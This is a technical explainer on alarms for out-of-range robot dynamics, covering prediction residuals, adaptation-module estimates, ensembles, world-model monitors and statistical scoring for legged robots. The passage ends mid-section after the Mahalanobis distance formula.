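# Prediction errors and adaptation-module estimates as alarms for out-of-range robot dynamics

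## The two warning signals and what "out of range" means

Engineers usually train a learned walking controller in simulation and then copy it onto a physical robot. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) explain in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* that learning a stable gait takes tens of millions of trial-and-error interactions, which would require months of continuous running on hardware and cause falls and worn parts. But the controller is dependable only under physical conditions close to the simulated ones, and a robot can drift away from those conditions while every sensor reading still looks ordinary.

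Two quantities available on a running robot may warn of out-of-range dynamics. One is the difference between the motion a model predicted and the robot's actual motion. The other is the estimate of hidden physical conditions, such as the weight of a load, that many newer controllers already compute to adjust their behavior.

### The control loop

A convenient example is the A1, a four-legged robot of about 12 kg from the company Unitree, on which Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, tested a method they call rapid motor adaptation. The robot's state is a list of 30 numbers: the angles and velocities of its 12 motorized joints, the roll and pitch of the torso, and whether each foot is touching the ground. Nothing in the list measures floor friction or payload. One hundred times a second the policy, a neural network, turns the state into an action, which here means 12 target joint angles.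 A joint controller then converts each target into a motor torque $\tau$ by a spring-like rule:

$$\tau = K_p(\hat q - q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

Here $\hat q$ is the target angle, $q$ the actual angle and $\dot q$ the joint's velocity. The gains $K_p$ and $K_d$ (55 and 0.8 on this robot) set the joint's stiffness and damping. Torque, gravity and the push of the ground produce the motion, the sensors measure the result as the next state, and the loop starts again. The robot's dynamics are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. This rule depends on mass, friction, motor response and contact.

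The spring-like rule also explains why hidden conditions show up in ordinary joint readings. A knee that needs 11 newton-metres to hold still has to sit 0.2 radians away from its target, since 55 × 0.2 = 11. If added load raises the requirement to 16.5 newton-metres, the same command leaves the knee 0.3 radians away. Both signals rely on this difference in motion under the same command.

### Domain randomization and its edges

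Nobody knows a robot's exact mass, friction and motor response in advance, and all of them change in use. Domain randomization deals with this by training the policy in many simulations, with physical parameters drawn at random from set ranges. For the A1, Kumar and colleagues drew the payload from 0 to 6 kg, the friction coefficient from 0.05 to 4.5 and the motor strength from 0.90 to 1.10 of its nominal value. They also redrew the values occasionally during an episode to include sudden changes in training. Training took roughly 24 hours on a desktop machine and covered 1.2 billion steps, or about 139 days of walking at 100 steps a second.

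A parameter's training range is the interval from which training samples its values. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train these policies, adjusts the network based only on what happens under the sampled values. If training samples payloads only up to 6 kg, the policy is never rewarded or penalized for what it does with a 9 kg payload, so its behavior there is extrapolation.

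Randomization ranges can easily exclude the real robot. In a small example from *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026), the randomization was centered on a mistaken prior estimate and drew the mass from 0.5 to 1.5. The true mass was 2.0, so the true system could never appear in training. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) notes more generally that the real system is not guaranteed to lie inside the ranges an engineer picked. Wider ranges help only up to a point. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a policy optimized across very different dynamics may favor actions that are safe in all of them, and so move too cautiously even on the nominal robot.

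A robot does not necessarily fail when its dynamics leave the training range, though. Kumar and colleagues' robot carried loads up to 12 kg, equal to its body weight and twice the training maximum, with a high success rate. With adaptation switched off, the same policy mostly stopped making progress above 8 kg, although it rarely fell. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), by contrast, a legged robot trained with only ordinary randomization failed every trial with 15 kg on its back, sagging and stepping irregularly, and every trial on oiled ground. An alarm for out-of-range dynamics therefore warns that the results from training no longer apply, but it does not show how close the robot is to falling, which varies a good deal from one policy to another.

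### Parametric and structural departures

A departure from a robot's training conditions is parametric when something the simulator can already vary takes a value outside the training range. Examples are a 9 kg load on the A1, a motor at 80% of its strength, and a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.03. A departure is structural when the simulator lacks the relevant physics. This happens, for example, if the simulator has no parameter for a loose cable that swings under the body and tugs at one leg, or for ground that sinks under each foot. No setting of payload, friction and motor strength then reproduces these effects exactly.

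Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, give this distinction a mathematical form. They show that randomizing a simulator's parameters has the same effect as leaving the simulator at its nominal settings and adding an extra torque at the joints:

$$D_0(s,\ddot q) = u + \delta(s;p)$$

Here $D_0$ is the total torque needed in the nominal simulator to produce joint acceleration $\ddot q$ in state $s$, accounting for inertia, velocity-dependent forces, gravity and contact. The commanded torque is $u$, and $\delta$ is the extra torque, which depends on the state and the parameter values $p$. The simulator's equations fix the form of $\delta$, and randomization only varies $p$. Reality also differs from the nominal simulator by some extra torque. The departure is parametric if a value of $p$ outside the training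 range would produce that torque, and structural if no value of $p$ would.

Cha and colleagues name several effects that simplified motor models miss. Stribeck friction drops as a joint begins to move, hysteresis in the gears makes their response depend on the preceding motion, and cogging torque is a magnetic ripple that varies with the motor's angle. These effects occur in healthy robots. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* calls unmodeled friction, backlash, latency and contact the dominant error in real transfers, which fitting mass and length cannot remove.

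Whether a departure is structural or parametric depends on the simulator as much as on the world. Soft carpet is a structural departure if the simulator models only rigid ground, but a parametric one if the simulator has a stiffness setting. If training kept that setting fixed, any other stiffness is out of range. Structural departures are not always more dangerous than parametric ones. Kumar and colleagues never included sinking ground in training, yet their robot crossed sand and mud without failing in any trial.

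Out-of-range dynamics affect an alarm differently depending on whether a correct estimate exists. If a robot is carrying 9 kg, there is a correct payload estimate. But if a cable is loose, a module that estimates only payload, friction and motor strength can't represent the fault correctly and has to output some mixture of the three.

### The two signals on a walking robot

The prediction residual is the observed next state minus the state that a dynamics model predicted from the current state and action:

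$$r_t = s_{t+1} - \hat f(s_t, a_t)$$

The model $\hat f$ may be a physics simulator or a neural network fitted to recorded motion. Suppose it describes the A1 without a load, and someone straps 9 kg to the robot's back. For the same targets, the knees rise more slowly than the model predicts, and the residual is biased in one direction step after step. On a slippery floor, the error is more likely to come in bursts, when a foot that should hold slides. A weak motor causes errors mostly at its own joint.

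The other signal comes from the adaptation module, a network that estimates hidden physical conditions from recent states and actions and passes the estimate to the policy. Engineers train it in simulation, where the true conditions are known. Kumar and colleagues' module takes the last 50 steps of motion, or half a second, and updates its estimate about ten times a second. The estimate is latent, a vector of eight numbers without physical units, which they call "extrinsics." Other modules produce an explicit estimate in physical units, such as kilograms of payload. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) compares the two on a quadruped and picks the explicit form for hardware trials because people can check its numbers during a run.

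Kumar and colleagues recorded such an estimate while a robot, its feet wrapped in plastic, crossed an oil-covered plastic sheet. In the run they plot, the robot began to slip at about two seconds, and two plotted components of the vector shifted. The gait then returned to roughly its old rhythm, with somewhat higher torques, but the two components stayed at their new values, so the estimate still reflected the slippery floor after the robot had recovered. This is one trial, and the oil may well have been within the training range for friction, which reached down to 0.05. The trace therefore shows that the estimate responds to changed conditions, but not that it can tell in-range conditions from out-of-range ones.

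Some controllers already set thresholds on both quantities. Bao and colleagues report that designers of latent estimators trigger a reset when the prediction residual, or the jump from one estimate to the next, exceeds a preset limit. The reset is meant to keep the estimator working properly, but a supervisor could treat the same event as a warning.

### An older pair of tools

Control engineers were monitoring machines in both ways long before anyone trained a walking policy. *Process fault detection based on modeling and estimation methods* (Isermann, 1984) surveyed the early work, and *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Isermann, 2004) described the two techniques side by side. An engineer can run a fixed model in parallel with the machine and watch the difference between their outputs, or keep re-estimating the machine's parameters and watch for a change.

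One of Isermann's cases is the electric motor that moves a cabin-pressure valve on a passenger aircraft. From voltage, current, speed and position, the monitoring software computed three parameter estimates (electrical resistance, magnetic flux linkage and friction) and four residuals. The experimenters introduced five faults. Changes in the motor itself showed clearly in the parameter estimates and constant sensor offsets in the residuals, though each kind of fault also had some effect on the other signal. The estimates needed excitation, meaning movement that makes a parameter affect the measured signals. Isermann advised relying on the residuals alone when the motor's input was nearly constant, perhaps with a short test signal to find the cause. Together, the two techniques covered the possible faults well.

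That result is encouraging for robots, but an adaptation module differs from Isermann's estimator, which was meant to find the correct values of three motor parameters from physically meaningful equations. Kumar and colleagues say their vector need not be correct in any "ground truth" sense, as long as it leads the policy to the right action. An alarm built on such a vector therefore uses it for a purpose it wasn't trained for.

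### Silent absorption

Silent absorption occurs when the model, the estimate or the controller compensates for an out-of-range effect, so that no alarm signal crosses its threshold. Feedback controllers are designed to cancel disturbances, and they counteract a fault's effects in the same way. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) notes that this makes faults harder to detect in a closed loop.

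Sconyers, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnosis of Fault Modes Masked by Control Loops*, simulated a hovercraft that had to pass through five target circles. They recorded the motor commands from a healthy run, then replayed them without feedback while the left motor delivered 20% less thrust. The craft missed its targets, and the problem was clear after the second one. With feedback on and the same fault, the craft followed the course, and its path showed little sign of the fault.

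Such compensation uses up reserves, so the robot may keep walking while its margin shrinks. Baldo, Tamssaouet and colleagues, in *Monitoring Model Drift in Feedback-Controlled Systems via Efficacy and Efficiency Metrics*, describe how a controller maintains near-normal tracking by increasing its effort until it saturates. For example, a quadruped's knee motor might be able to deliver 30 newton-metres and normally peak at 15, but peak at 24 under a heavy load. The robot walks as before, but the motor can no longer supply an extra 10 newton-metres during a stumble, which it could do without the load.

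A controller can mask a change in dynamics more easily in the robot's path than in the prediction residual, because the residual takes the commanded action into account. If the policy pushes the knee's target further out to hold up a load, a model of the unloaded robot predicts that the knee will rise, but the knee stays where it is. A model refitted on data from the loaded robot predicts the motion correctly, so the residual disappears. The adaptation module's estimate can also fail as a warning, by settling on an ordinary-looking value that happens to produce good walking.

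### Measuring an alarm

Researchers compare alarms by running them on cases already known to be in or out of range. The true-positive rate is the share of out-of-range cases that set off the alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of in-range cases that do. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-range case gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen in-range case. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

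A detector's AUROC can vary widely with the fault it is tested on. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated moon lander. A detector based on prediction errors scored 0.927 when every change of state was larger than it should have been, but only 0.636 when the same distortion applied to just one of the four engine commands. Timing can also inflate a score. One of the eight detectors had a high raw score largely because its output differed between the early and late parts of an episode, whether or not there was a fault. Its score fell to 0.539 when Mittag and colleagues compared faulty and clean runs at the same moments.

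A robot also needs an alarm threshold, which AUROC does not provide. At 100 checks a second, a false-positive rate of 1% per check means one false alarm per second on average.

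## Building a model whose prediction errors can be watched

To monitor a prediction residual, an engineer first needs a model to make the predictions, and that model's own mistakes end up in the residual together with any change in the robot. Write $f$ for the rule that governs the robot's motion now, $f_0$ for the rule under normal conditions and $\hat f$ for the model, which approximates $f_0$. The residual then has three parts:

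$$r_t = s_{t+1}-\hat f(s_t,a_t) = \underbrace{f(s_t,a_t)-f_0(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{changed dynamics}} + \underbrace{f_0(s_t,a_t)-\hat f(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{model error}} + \varepsilon_t$$

The last term, $\varepsilon_t$, is sensor noise and random variation. The sensors measure only the total, so a healthy robot with a poor model can produce the same residual as an overloaded robot with a good one. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* that a large residual may just mean that the motion is hard to predict, perhaps because one command has several normal outcomes or the network is too small.

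The entries of the residual also have different units, with joint angles in radians and joint velocities in radians per second, and the velocity errors are usually larger. A common remedy is to divide each error by its usual size on a healthy robot. An angle error of 0.05 radians where 0.01 is normal then becomes 5, and a velocity error of 0.5 radians per second where 0.4 is normal becomes 1.25.

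### One step or many

A model can predict further ahead by taking its own output as the next input. Starting from the measured state, $\hat s_{t|t}=s_t$, it computes

$$\hat s_{t+k+1|t}=\hat f(\hat s_{t+k|t},\,a_{t+k}),\qquad r_t^{(H)}=s_{t+H}-\hat s_{t+H|t}$$

The actions are those the robot commanded, and the horizon $H$ is the number of steps predicted ahead. A longer horizon makes small, steady effects easier to see. Suppose a load lowers a joint's acceleration by 0.5 rad/s². At 100 steps a second, the velocity is off by 0.005 rad/s after one step, which sensor noise may well hide. After 30 steps, the velocity is off by 0.15 rad/s and the angle by about 0.02 rad. But the model's own errors also accumulate, because each prediction builds on the last.

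*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) compared prediction horizons of 1, 10 and 20 steps on seven simulated machines. Slow sensor drift was much easier to detect at the longer horizons, while a sensor that suddenly went dead was easier to detect at one step. One step was also slightly better for detecting changed physics, where longer horizons mostly added delay. But these physics changes were sudden, so this result may not hold for gradual wear.

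### Rigid-body models and the momentum observer

The oldest kind of predictor needs no training data. An engineer writes the equations of motion using the masses, lengths and inertias in the robot's design files. The engineer then either steps a simulator forward from each measured state or solves the equations for an unknown force. Makers of robot arms use the second approach to detect when an arm has hit a person. *Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017) reviews such model-based methods and compares them experimentally. The momentum observer is one of the main methods.

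For an arm with joint angles $q$, the equations of motion are

$$M(q)\,\ddot q + C(q,\dot q)\,\dot q + g(q) = \tau + \tau_{\text{ext}}$$

where $M$ is the inertia matrix, $C\dot q$ collects the velocity-dependent forces, $g$ is gravity, $\tau$ is the motor torque and $\tau_{\text{ext}}$ is the torque from anything the model leaves out. Solving directly for $\tau_{\text{ext}}$ requires the acceleration $\ddot q$. Most robots can get this only by differentiating their angle readings twice, which amplifies noise. The observer works with the momentum $p = M\dot q$ instead, which requires only angles and velocities. Its rate of change is $\dot p = \tau + \tau_{\text{ext}} + C^\top\dot q - g$. The observer adds up the known terms over time and compares the total with the momentum the arm actually has:

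$$r(t) = K_O\left[\,p(t)-p(0)-\int_0^t\left(\tau + C^\top\dot q - g + r\right)ds\right]$$

Differentiating this expression gives $\dot r = K_O(\tau_{\text{ext}}-r)$, so $r$ follows the unexplained torque with a short lag. With a gain $K_O$ of 50 per second, $r$ reaches 63% of a sudden torque within 20 milliseconds. A higher gain shortens the lag but passes more noise.

This residual is a torque, whereas the one-step residual is a difference between states. The two are closely related because a missing torque shifts the next velocity by about $\Delta t\,M^{-1}\tau_{\text{ext}}$, where $\Delta t$ is the length of a step. The torque is easier to interpret. For example, an unmodeled kilogram at the end of a horizontal half-metre arm appears as about 5 newton-metres at the shoulder. The method can also work without torque sensors or external sensors, as in Shivesh Kumar's implementation on the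 COMPI robot (*Sensor-less Collision Detection and Isolation*, 2016). If a controller calculates the motor torque rather than measuring it, a weak motor shows up as an external torque that opposes the command.

However, $r$ also includes everything missing from the equations, even on a healthy robot, such as the gear friction and hysteresis that Cha and colleagues list. If unmodeled friction normally varies by 2 newton-metres, a change of 1.5 is hard to notice. Walking complicates this further because the ground constantly pushes on the feet, so $\tau_{\text{ext}}$ is far from zero even when nothing is wrong, and an engineer has to measure or model the foot forces and subtract them. If the forces are modeled, a foot that lands slightly earlier than the model predicts causes a brief spike. Learned predictors avoid some of this work by fitting friction and contact from recorded motion.

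### Probabilistic ensembles

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) introduced the predictor that later studies most often use for comparison, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM. An engineer records the trained policy under normal conditions and trains several networks on the recording, each on a different random resample of it. Each network takes the current state and action and outputs a probability distribution over the next state. On the running robot, every network draws several candidate next states from its distribution, and the score is the squared distance from the observed state to the nearest candidate:

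$$z_t=\min_{m,k}\left\|s_{t+1}-\hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1}\right\|^2$$

Here $m$ indexes the networks and $k$ the draws. Because the score is a minimum, it is low whenever at least one candidate is close to the actual motion. If a foot on gravel sometimes slips in normal operation, some candidates will include a slip, and an actual slip gets a low score. However, a fault can also get a low score when the predicted distribution is wide enough to cover the faulty motion.

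The recording also determines what counts as normal. A predictor trained only on an unloaded robot will flag a 5 kg payload as a deviation, although a policy trained on payloads up to 6 kg should handle it. Training the predictor on the same randomized simulations as the policy would widen its distribution to cover loads from 0 to 6 kg, so a low score would roughly mean that the robot is within the policy's training range. But it would also make a 7 kg load harder to detect.

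PEDM's early results depended heavily on the disturbance. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues tested it in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with a small arm, with two settings of each disturbance. On the cart, its AUROC was 0.60 and 0.90 for the two changes in body mass, and 0.59 and 1.0 for the two added forces. On the arm, its AUROC for changes in body mass was 0.64 and 0.56, not much better than guessing.

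The lunar-lander benchmark of Mittag and colleagues shows more clearly how much the size of a disturbance matters. PEDM scored 0.927 when changes of state were 2.2 times their normal size, 0.826 when they were 1.6 times normal, and 0.608 when they were 1.15 times normal. PEDM also had the highest score of the eight detectors, 0.869, when the same distortion grew gradually over 200 steps.

It is less clear that the ensemble is worth the extra computation. In their later study, Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies in each of six simulated environments, including a four-legged and a humanoid robot, and fitted every detector on 30 normal episodes per policy. PEDM averaged 0.917, while a single network that outputs one predicted state, with no distribution, averaged 0.911. PEDM took about 222 microseconds per step and the single network 0.6. Another single-network detector did better than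 both, at about 0.96. It scored how unlikely each residual was after correcting for the normal error at that point in the episode, then averaged the scores over 20 steps. Mittag and colleagues had included it only as a control for a detector that also predicted backward in time, but the backward model brought no measurable benefit.

These averages are weak evidence about changed physics, because three of the four disturbances tested altered only the recorded observations and the fourth was a stuck actuator. The lunar lander was one of the few environments where Mittag and colleagues could also test scaled dynamics. Over five strengths, PEDM averaged 0.790 and the plain single network 0.686, so the ensemble helped. The detector with the extra backward model scored 0.805. The difference in computing time may not matter much on a robot that runs 100 steps a second, since each step lasts 10,000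 microseconds. However, they timed whole recorded episodes and divided by the number of steps, and checking one step at a time on a small onboard computer would probably be slower.

### Modeling the dynamics or modeling the policy's habits

Unlike the predictors above, which all take the action as an input, the main detector of Danesh and Fern predicts each sensor reading from the earlier readings alone. It is a recurrent implicit quantile network, or RIQN. "Recurrent" means that it carries a memory from step to step, and "quantile" means that it learns a whole distribution for the next reading rather than one value. Danesh and Fern combined five such models, drew eight samples from each, and scored each moment by the average distance between the 40 samples and the actual reading.

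Training used 10,000 normal runs per machine, and testing used 1,000 runs for each of eight disturbances. Four disturbances corrupted the sensors, and the other four changed the physics through wind from either side, stronger or weaker gravity, and altered parts such as heavier links or different motor power. For predictions one step ahead, the AUROC for sensor faults was at least 0.98 on six of the seven machines, while for changed physics it ranged from 0.78 to 0.87. Alarms for changed physics came 2.6 to 6.7 steps after the change on average, but between 7% and 16% of normal time steps also set off an alarm, too many for the detector to be useful on a robot. The changes were deliberately mild because a machine that falls over at once is trivial to detect. For the simulated quadruped, for example, gravity rose by at most 7%. Without memory, the average score on the quadruped fell from 0.865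 to 0.798.

Because RIQN has no action input, it learns the robot and its policy as a single system. In the simplest case, where the next state depends only on the current one, such a model learns

$$p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)=\int p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a)\,\pi(a\mid s_t)\,da$$

where $\pi(a\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a$. A change in either factor changes the result. Suppose the normal recordings show a quadruped walking straight ahead, and an operator then steers it into a sharp turn. The floor, the load and the motors are the same as before. A dynamics model receives the new joint targets and has a chance of predicting the turn, but a behavior model expects the robot to continue straight ahead and reports an error. A software update that changes the gait would have the same effect.

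Leaving out the action can also hide real faults. If the policy might reasonably take any of several actions in a state, the behavior model has to allow for all their outcomes, and a faulty motion may fall among them. Mittag and colleagues ran the same detector with and without the action. With the action, its AUROC was 0.010 higher and its alarms came about six steps sooner. An earlier pilot had found an AUROC gain of 0.09, but it used only one policy and did not compare faulty and normal runs at the same moments. They attribute the small gain of 0.010 to their policies, which nearly always chose the same action in a given state. The gain might be larger on a robot that takes varied commands from a person, but they did not test this.

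The choice of action input also affects which changes in the robot cause prediction errors. If the model receives the commanded joint targets, both a heavy load and a weak motor cause errors. If it receives the torque measured at each motor, only the load does, because the measured torque already reflects the motor's weakness. Running both versions could help separate the two causes.

A behavior model is still a reasonable choice for a supervisor who wants to know whether the policy is in an unfamiliar situation, whatever the cause, but its alarm does not necessarily mean that the dynamics have changed.

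### A Gaussian-process model on a real quadruped

In *Out of Distribution Detection via Domain-Informed Gaussian Process State Space Models*, Marco, Morley and Tomlin (2023) tested a learned dynamics model on a real walking robot, the Unitree Go1. The model is a Gaussian process, a regression method that gives an uncertainty with every prediction. Its state is the robot's position on the floor and the direction it faces, and its action is the commanded forward speed and turning rate. They trained it on ten minutes of data from the robot walking in circles on flat ground, recorded ten times a second.

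The model is a sum of 1,500 cosine waves with uncertain weights, so each random draw of the weights gives a complete candidate model of how the robot moves. At every time step, the monitor draws 20 candidates, rolls each forward for 30 steps (three seconds), and measures how far the predicted paths lie from the path the robot then takes. In the tests, a rope pulled the robot off its circular path for part of the way, rocks covered a stretch of the floor, or a person poked the robot with a pole.

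| Condition | Steps flagged by the monitor | Steps flagged with a standard Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary walking | 1.8% | 87% |
| Rope | 66.7% | 92.5% |
| Rocks | 64.4% | 98.7% |
| Poking | 79.0% | 97.3% |

The comparison model used the same data, but its waves did not match the recorded motion as well, and it flagged most of the ordinary walk. Its model error was large enough to hide the other two parts of the formula.

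The rates for rope, rocks and poking are shares of the whole run, including stretches where the rope was slack or the floor clear, so they do not measure how many disturbances the monitor missed. Marco and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.5 to scores they had rescaled after the runs, and a robot could not do that rescaling while walking. Position and heading came from a motion-capture system in the room. The model follows only the robot's path, so it would probably miss a weak knee that the built-in walking controller compensates for. The hovercraft in Sconyers and colleagues' simulation similarly stayed on course with a weak motor.

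### World models as monitors

Some reinforcement-learning methods already train a network, called a world model, to predict how the robot's observations will develop. The policy practices on these predictions instead of in the slower real environment. Engineers usually discard the world model after training, but in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) kept it running beside the policy. They used DreamerV3, which compresses each observation into a short internal description and predicts forward from there. At every step, their monitor predicts the next 16 observations, then averages the prediction errors once the real observations arrive.

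Their main argument for this choice is that the policy and the world model learn from the same experience, so a situation that is new to one should be new to the other. This is an assumption, and a policy may well handle a situation that its world model predicts badly.

Domberg and Schildbach's forecast also differs from the multi-step residual defined above because the policy picks an imagined action for each imagined state, whereas the residual uses the actions the robot takes. If a gust tilts a drone, the policy corrects for it, and the real actions then differ from the imagined ones. The forecast error therefore reflects both the change in motion and the policy's reaction to it.

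In simulation, they raised gravity by 50% while a two-legged figure was walking. It dropped to its knees, and the prediction error rose with each fall. In another run, they tripled the gear ratio of a robot arm's elbow while the arm was holding a ball in place. The average error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0, and the elbow's rotational velocity showed the clearest mismatch. But the error had peaked at around 1.5 earlier in the same run, while the arm was picking up the ball normally, so no single threshold on the average error would have caught the gear fault without also flagging the pickup. They also report that some changes were lost in the noise of the average but visible in individual readings.

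The last test used a real 600-gram quadcopter flying around a one-metre square. When someone hit it with a broomstick, the prediction error peaked clearly and then returned to its previous level. Without a disturbance, the error was higher and less steady than in simulation, and the predicted vertical velocity was always somewhat off because the real drone climbed more slowly than the simulated one. Each of these tests was a single run, so they show that the error responds to disturbances but do not give a detection rate.

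Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, compared two signals from one world model on a two-armed robot that plugs in data-center cables. The model takes a short history of camera images, joint readings and motor commands, and predicts a distribution over the next compressed image. One signal is the prediction error, and the other is the width of the predicted distribution, which the model computes before the next image arrives. They trained the model on normal runs only and used seven more normal runs to set the thresholds. Averaged over 32 recalibrations, the width flagged 95.1% of nine failed runs and correctly passed 87.9% of seven normal ones. For the prediction error, the figures were 87.5% and 88.3%. The gap in detected failures is less than one of the nine failed runs, so it is weak evidence that the width is better.

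The failures were mostly dropped cables, and a technician was steering the robot remotely. None of this involves a change in the robot's dynamics. In one recorded run, the width also rose during three abandoned attempts to grab a cable, which Ward and colleagues did not count as failures. They attribute the rise to the rarity of such attempts in the training data. In a separate simulated task, pushing a T-shaped block, the width generally increased when they halved or removed the friction, but also when they painted the block orange or green, which an alarm for changed dynamics would have to ignore.

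The predictors need very different amounts of information and computing:

| Predictor | Input | Output | Source of the model | Work per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum observer | Joint angles, velocities, motor torques | Unexplained torque at each joint | Design data, no training | A few matrix operations |
| PEDM | State and action | Samples of the next state | 30 normal episodes in Mittag and colleagues' tests | About 222 microseconds |
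| RIQN | Past sensor readings, no action | Samples of the next reading | 10,000 normal runs per machine | 40 samples |
| Gaussian process on the Go1 | Position, heading, commanded speeds | 20 paths over three seconds | Ten minutes of walking | 600 predicted steps |
| DreamerV3 monitor | Observations and the policy's imagined actions | 16 future observations | The policy's own training | 16 predicted steps |
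| Two-armed robot's world model | Recent images, joint readings and commands | Distribution over the next compressed image | 83 normal runs for training and validation | Less than about 0.11 seconds |

The last entry is a speed of just over nine checks a second on a data-center graphics processor. This is fast enough for slow cable work but only about a tenth the rate of a typical walking controller.

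### Unfamiliar states under unchanged physics

A dynamics model with the right inputs can still make large errors on a healthy robot, because its training data cover only the states the policy normally visits. If someone tips an unloaded quadruped onto its side, the legs obey the same physics as before, but the network has to extrapolate because the training data include no leg motion in that position. The model-error term grows while the changed-dynamics term stays at zero. A rigid-body model is less prone to this: its equations apply to every posture, although its friction and contact terms may not.

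An ensemble offers a way to tell the two cases apart. The disagreement among $M$ networks is the spread of their predictions around the average prediction $\bar s_{t+1}$:

$$d_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left\|\hat s^{(m)}_{t+1}-\bar s_{t+1}\right\|^2$$

Disagreement depends only on the inputs, since the formula does not include the observed next state. It tends to be low where the networks had plenty of training data and higher where they had little. Suppose a robot is standing in a familiar posture when an unfamiliar 9 kg load lands on its back. Five networks might all predict that the knee will extend by about 0.05 radians when it actually extends by 0.03, because nothing in the input yet reflects the load. For the robot lying on its side, the five predictions might range from 0.01 to 0.09 radians. A large residual with low disagreement therefore points to changed physics or a faulty sensor.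 If both are large, the model probably had little training data for such inputs, and the residual is weak evidence of either problem.

The results of Mittag and colleagues fit this account. Used alone as an alarm, disagreement averaged 0.864 on their four main disturbances, most of which put strange values into the observations. When they scaled the lunar lander's dynamics, disagreement scored only 0.536, while PEDM's residual scored 0.790. On a simulated two-link pendulum with scaled dynamics, disagreement scored 0.587 and a single network's residual scored 0.868. They tested the signals separately, so these figures do not show how often a rule combining them would identify the right cause.

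The separation is also clearest at the beginning, because changed physics soon carries the robot into unusual states, where disagreement rises as well. Under the 9 kg load, the knees sag further below their targets than in any normal recording, and that gap is part of the input. In the lunar-lander benchmark of Mittag and colleagues, the best detector of a stuck engine, with a score of 0.919, used only how common each state was, because the wrong thrust eventually took the lander to places it rarely visited. Logging which signal rose first would preserve some of the distinction. The order is harder to interpret when the network takes a long history as input, like the one on the two-armed robot, since the odd motion enters that history within a few steps and may even let the network adjust its predictions to the new conditions.

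Networks with the same design and similar training data can also agree on a wrong extrapolation, so low disagreement does not prove that a state is familiar. Comparing each state and action with those in the training data is a more direct check. Mittag and colleagues tried this kind of measure. It averaged 0.862 alone and did not improve their main detector when they combined the two scores with equal weight. But adding the scores hides whether the situation or the outcome was strange. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) instead defines the problem by the outcome, as a shift in the probability of the next state.

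Recording more varied motion reduces the problem. Marco and colleagues' ten minutes of circling, for instance, contain no sharp reversals, so a model fitted to them may mispredict the first one. Recording turns, stops, pushes and recoveries on a robot known to be in good condition gives the model examples of unusual motion under normal dynamics.

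## Turning prediction errors into an alarm

The A1's prediction residual is a list of 30 numbers, produced 100 times a second. Engineers usually turn these numbers into a yes-or-no signal for a supervisor in four steps. They scale each channel (one entry of the residual, such as the left knee's velocity error) by its expected spread, combine the channels into a score, accumulate the score over time, and set a threshold from recordings of a healthy robot. The choices at each step determine which faults the alarm can catch.

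### Scaling each channel

Instead of dividing each error by a fixed value for a healthy robot, an engineer can use the expected spread $\sigma_{t,i}$ that a probabilistic predictor outputs for channel $i$ at every step. The divisor can then be large when a foot lands and small in mid-swing. The scaled error is $z_{t,i}=r_{t,i}/\sigma_{t,i}$. Many detectors use it inside the negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable the observed value was under the model's Gaussian prediction:

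$$\ell_{t,i}=\tfrac12 z_{t,i}^2+\log\sigma_{t,i}+\tfrac12\log 2\pi$$

The $\log\sigma$ term stops a network from lowering its training loss by predicting a large spread everywhere. In an alarm, the same term raises the score whenever the model predicts a large spread, even if the error is zero. A tenfold increase in $\sigma$ adds 2.3 to the score, as much as a scaled error of about 2.1.

Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, tested the effect of dividing prediction errors by their predicted spread on a robotic crane driven by human operators. Removing this scaling lowered average precision (a ranking score with a maximum of 1.0) from 0.90 to 0.88 on motion-capture data and from 0.59 to 0.55 on noisier camera data.

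### Combining the channels

If the $d$ scaled errors are independent and Gaussian, the sum of their squares follows a chi-square distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, which has mean $d$ and variance $2d$:

$$Q_t=\sum_{i=1}^{d} z_{t,i}^2\sim\chi^2_d$$

The chi-square test raises an alarm when $Q_t$ exceeds a value that this distribution rarely reaches. Real channels are correlated, since one hard footfall disturbs every joint in the leg. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this with the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the residual on a healthy robot:

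$$D_t^2=(r_t-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(r_t-\mu)$$

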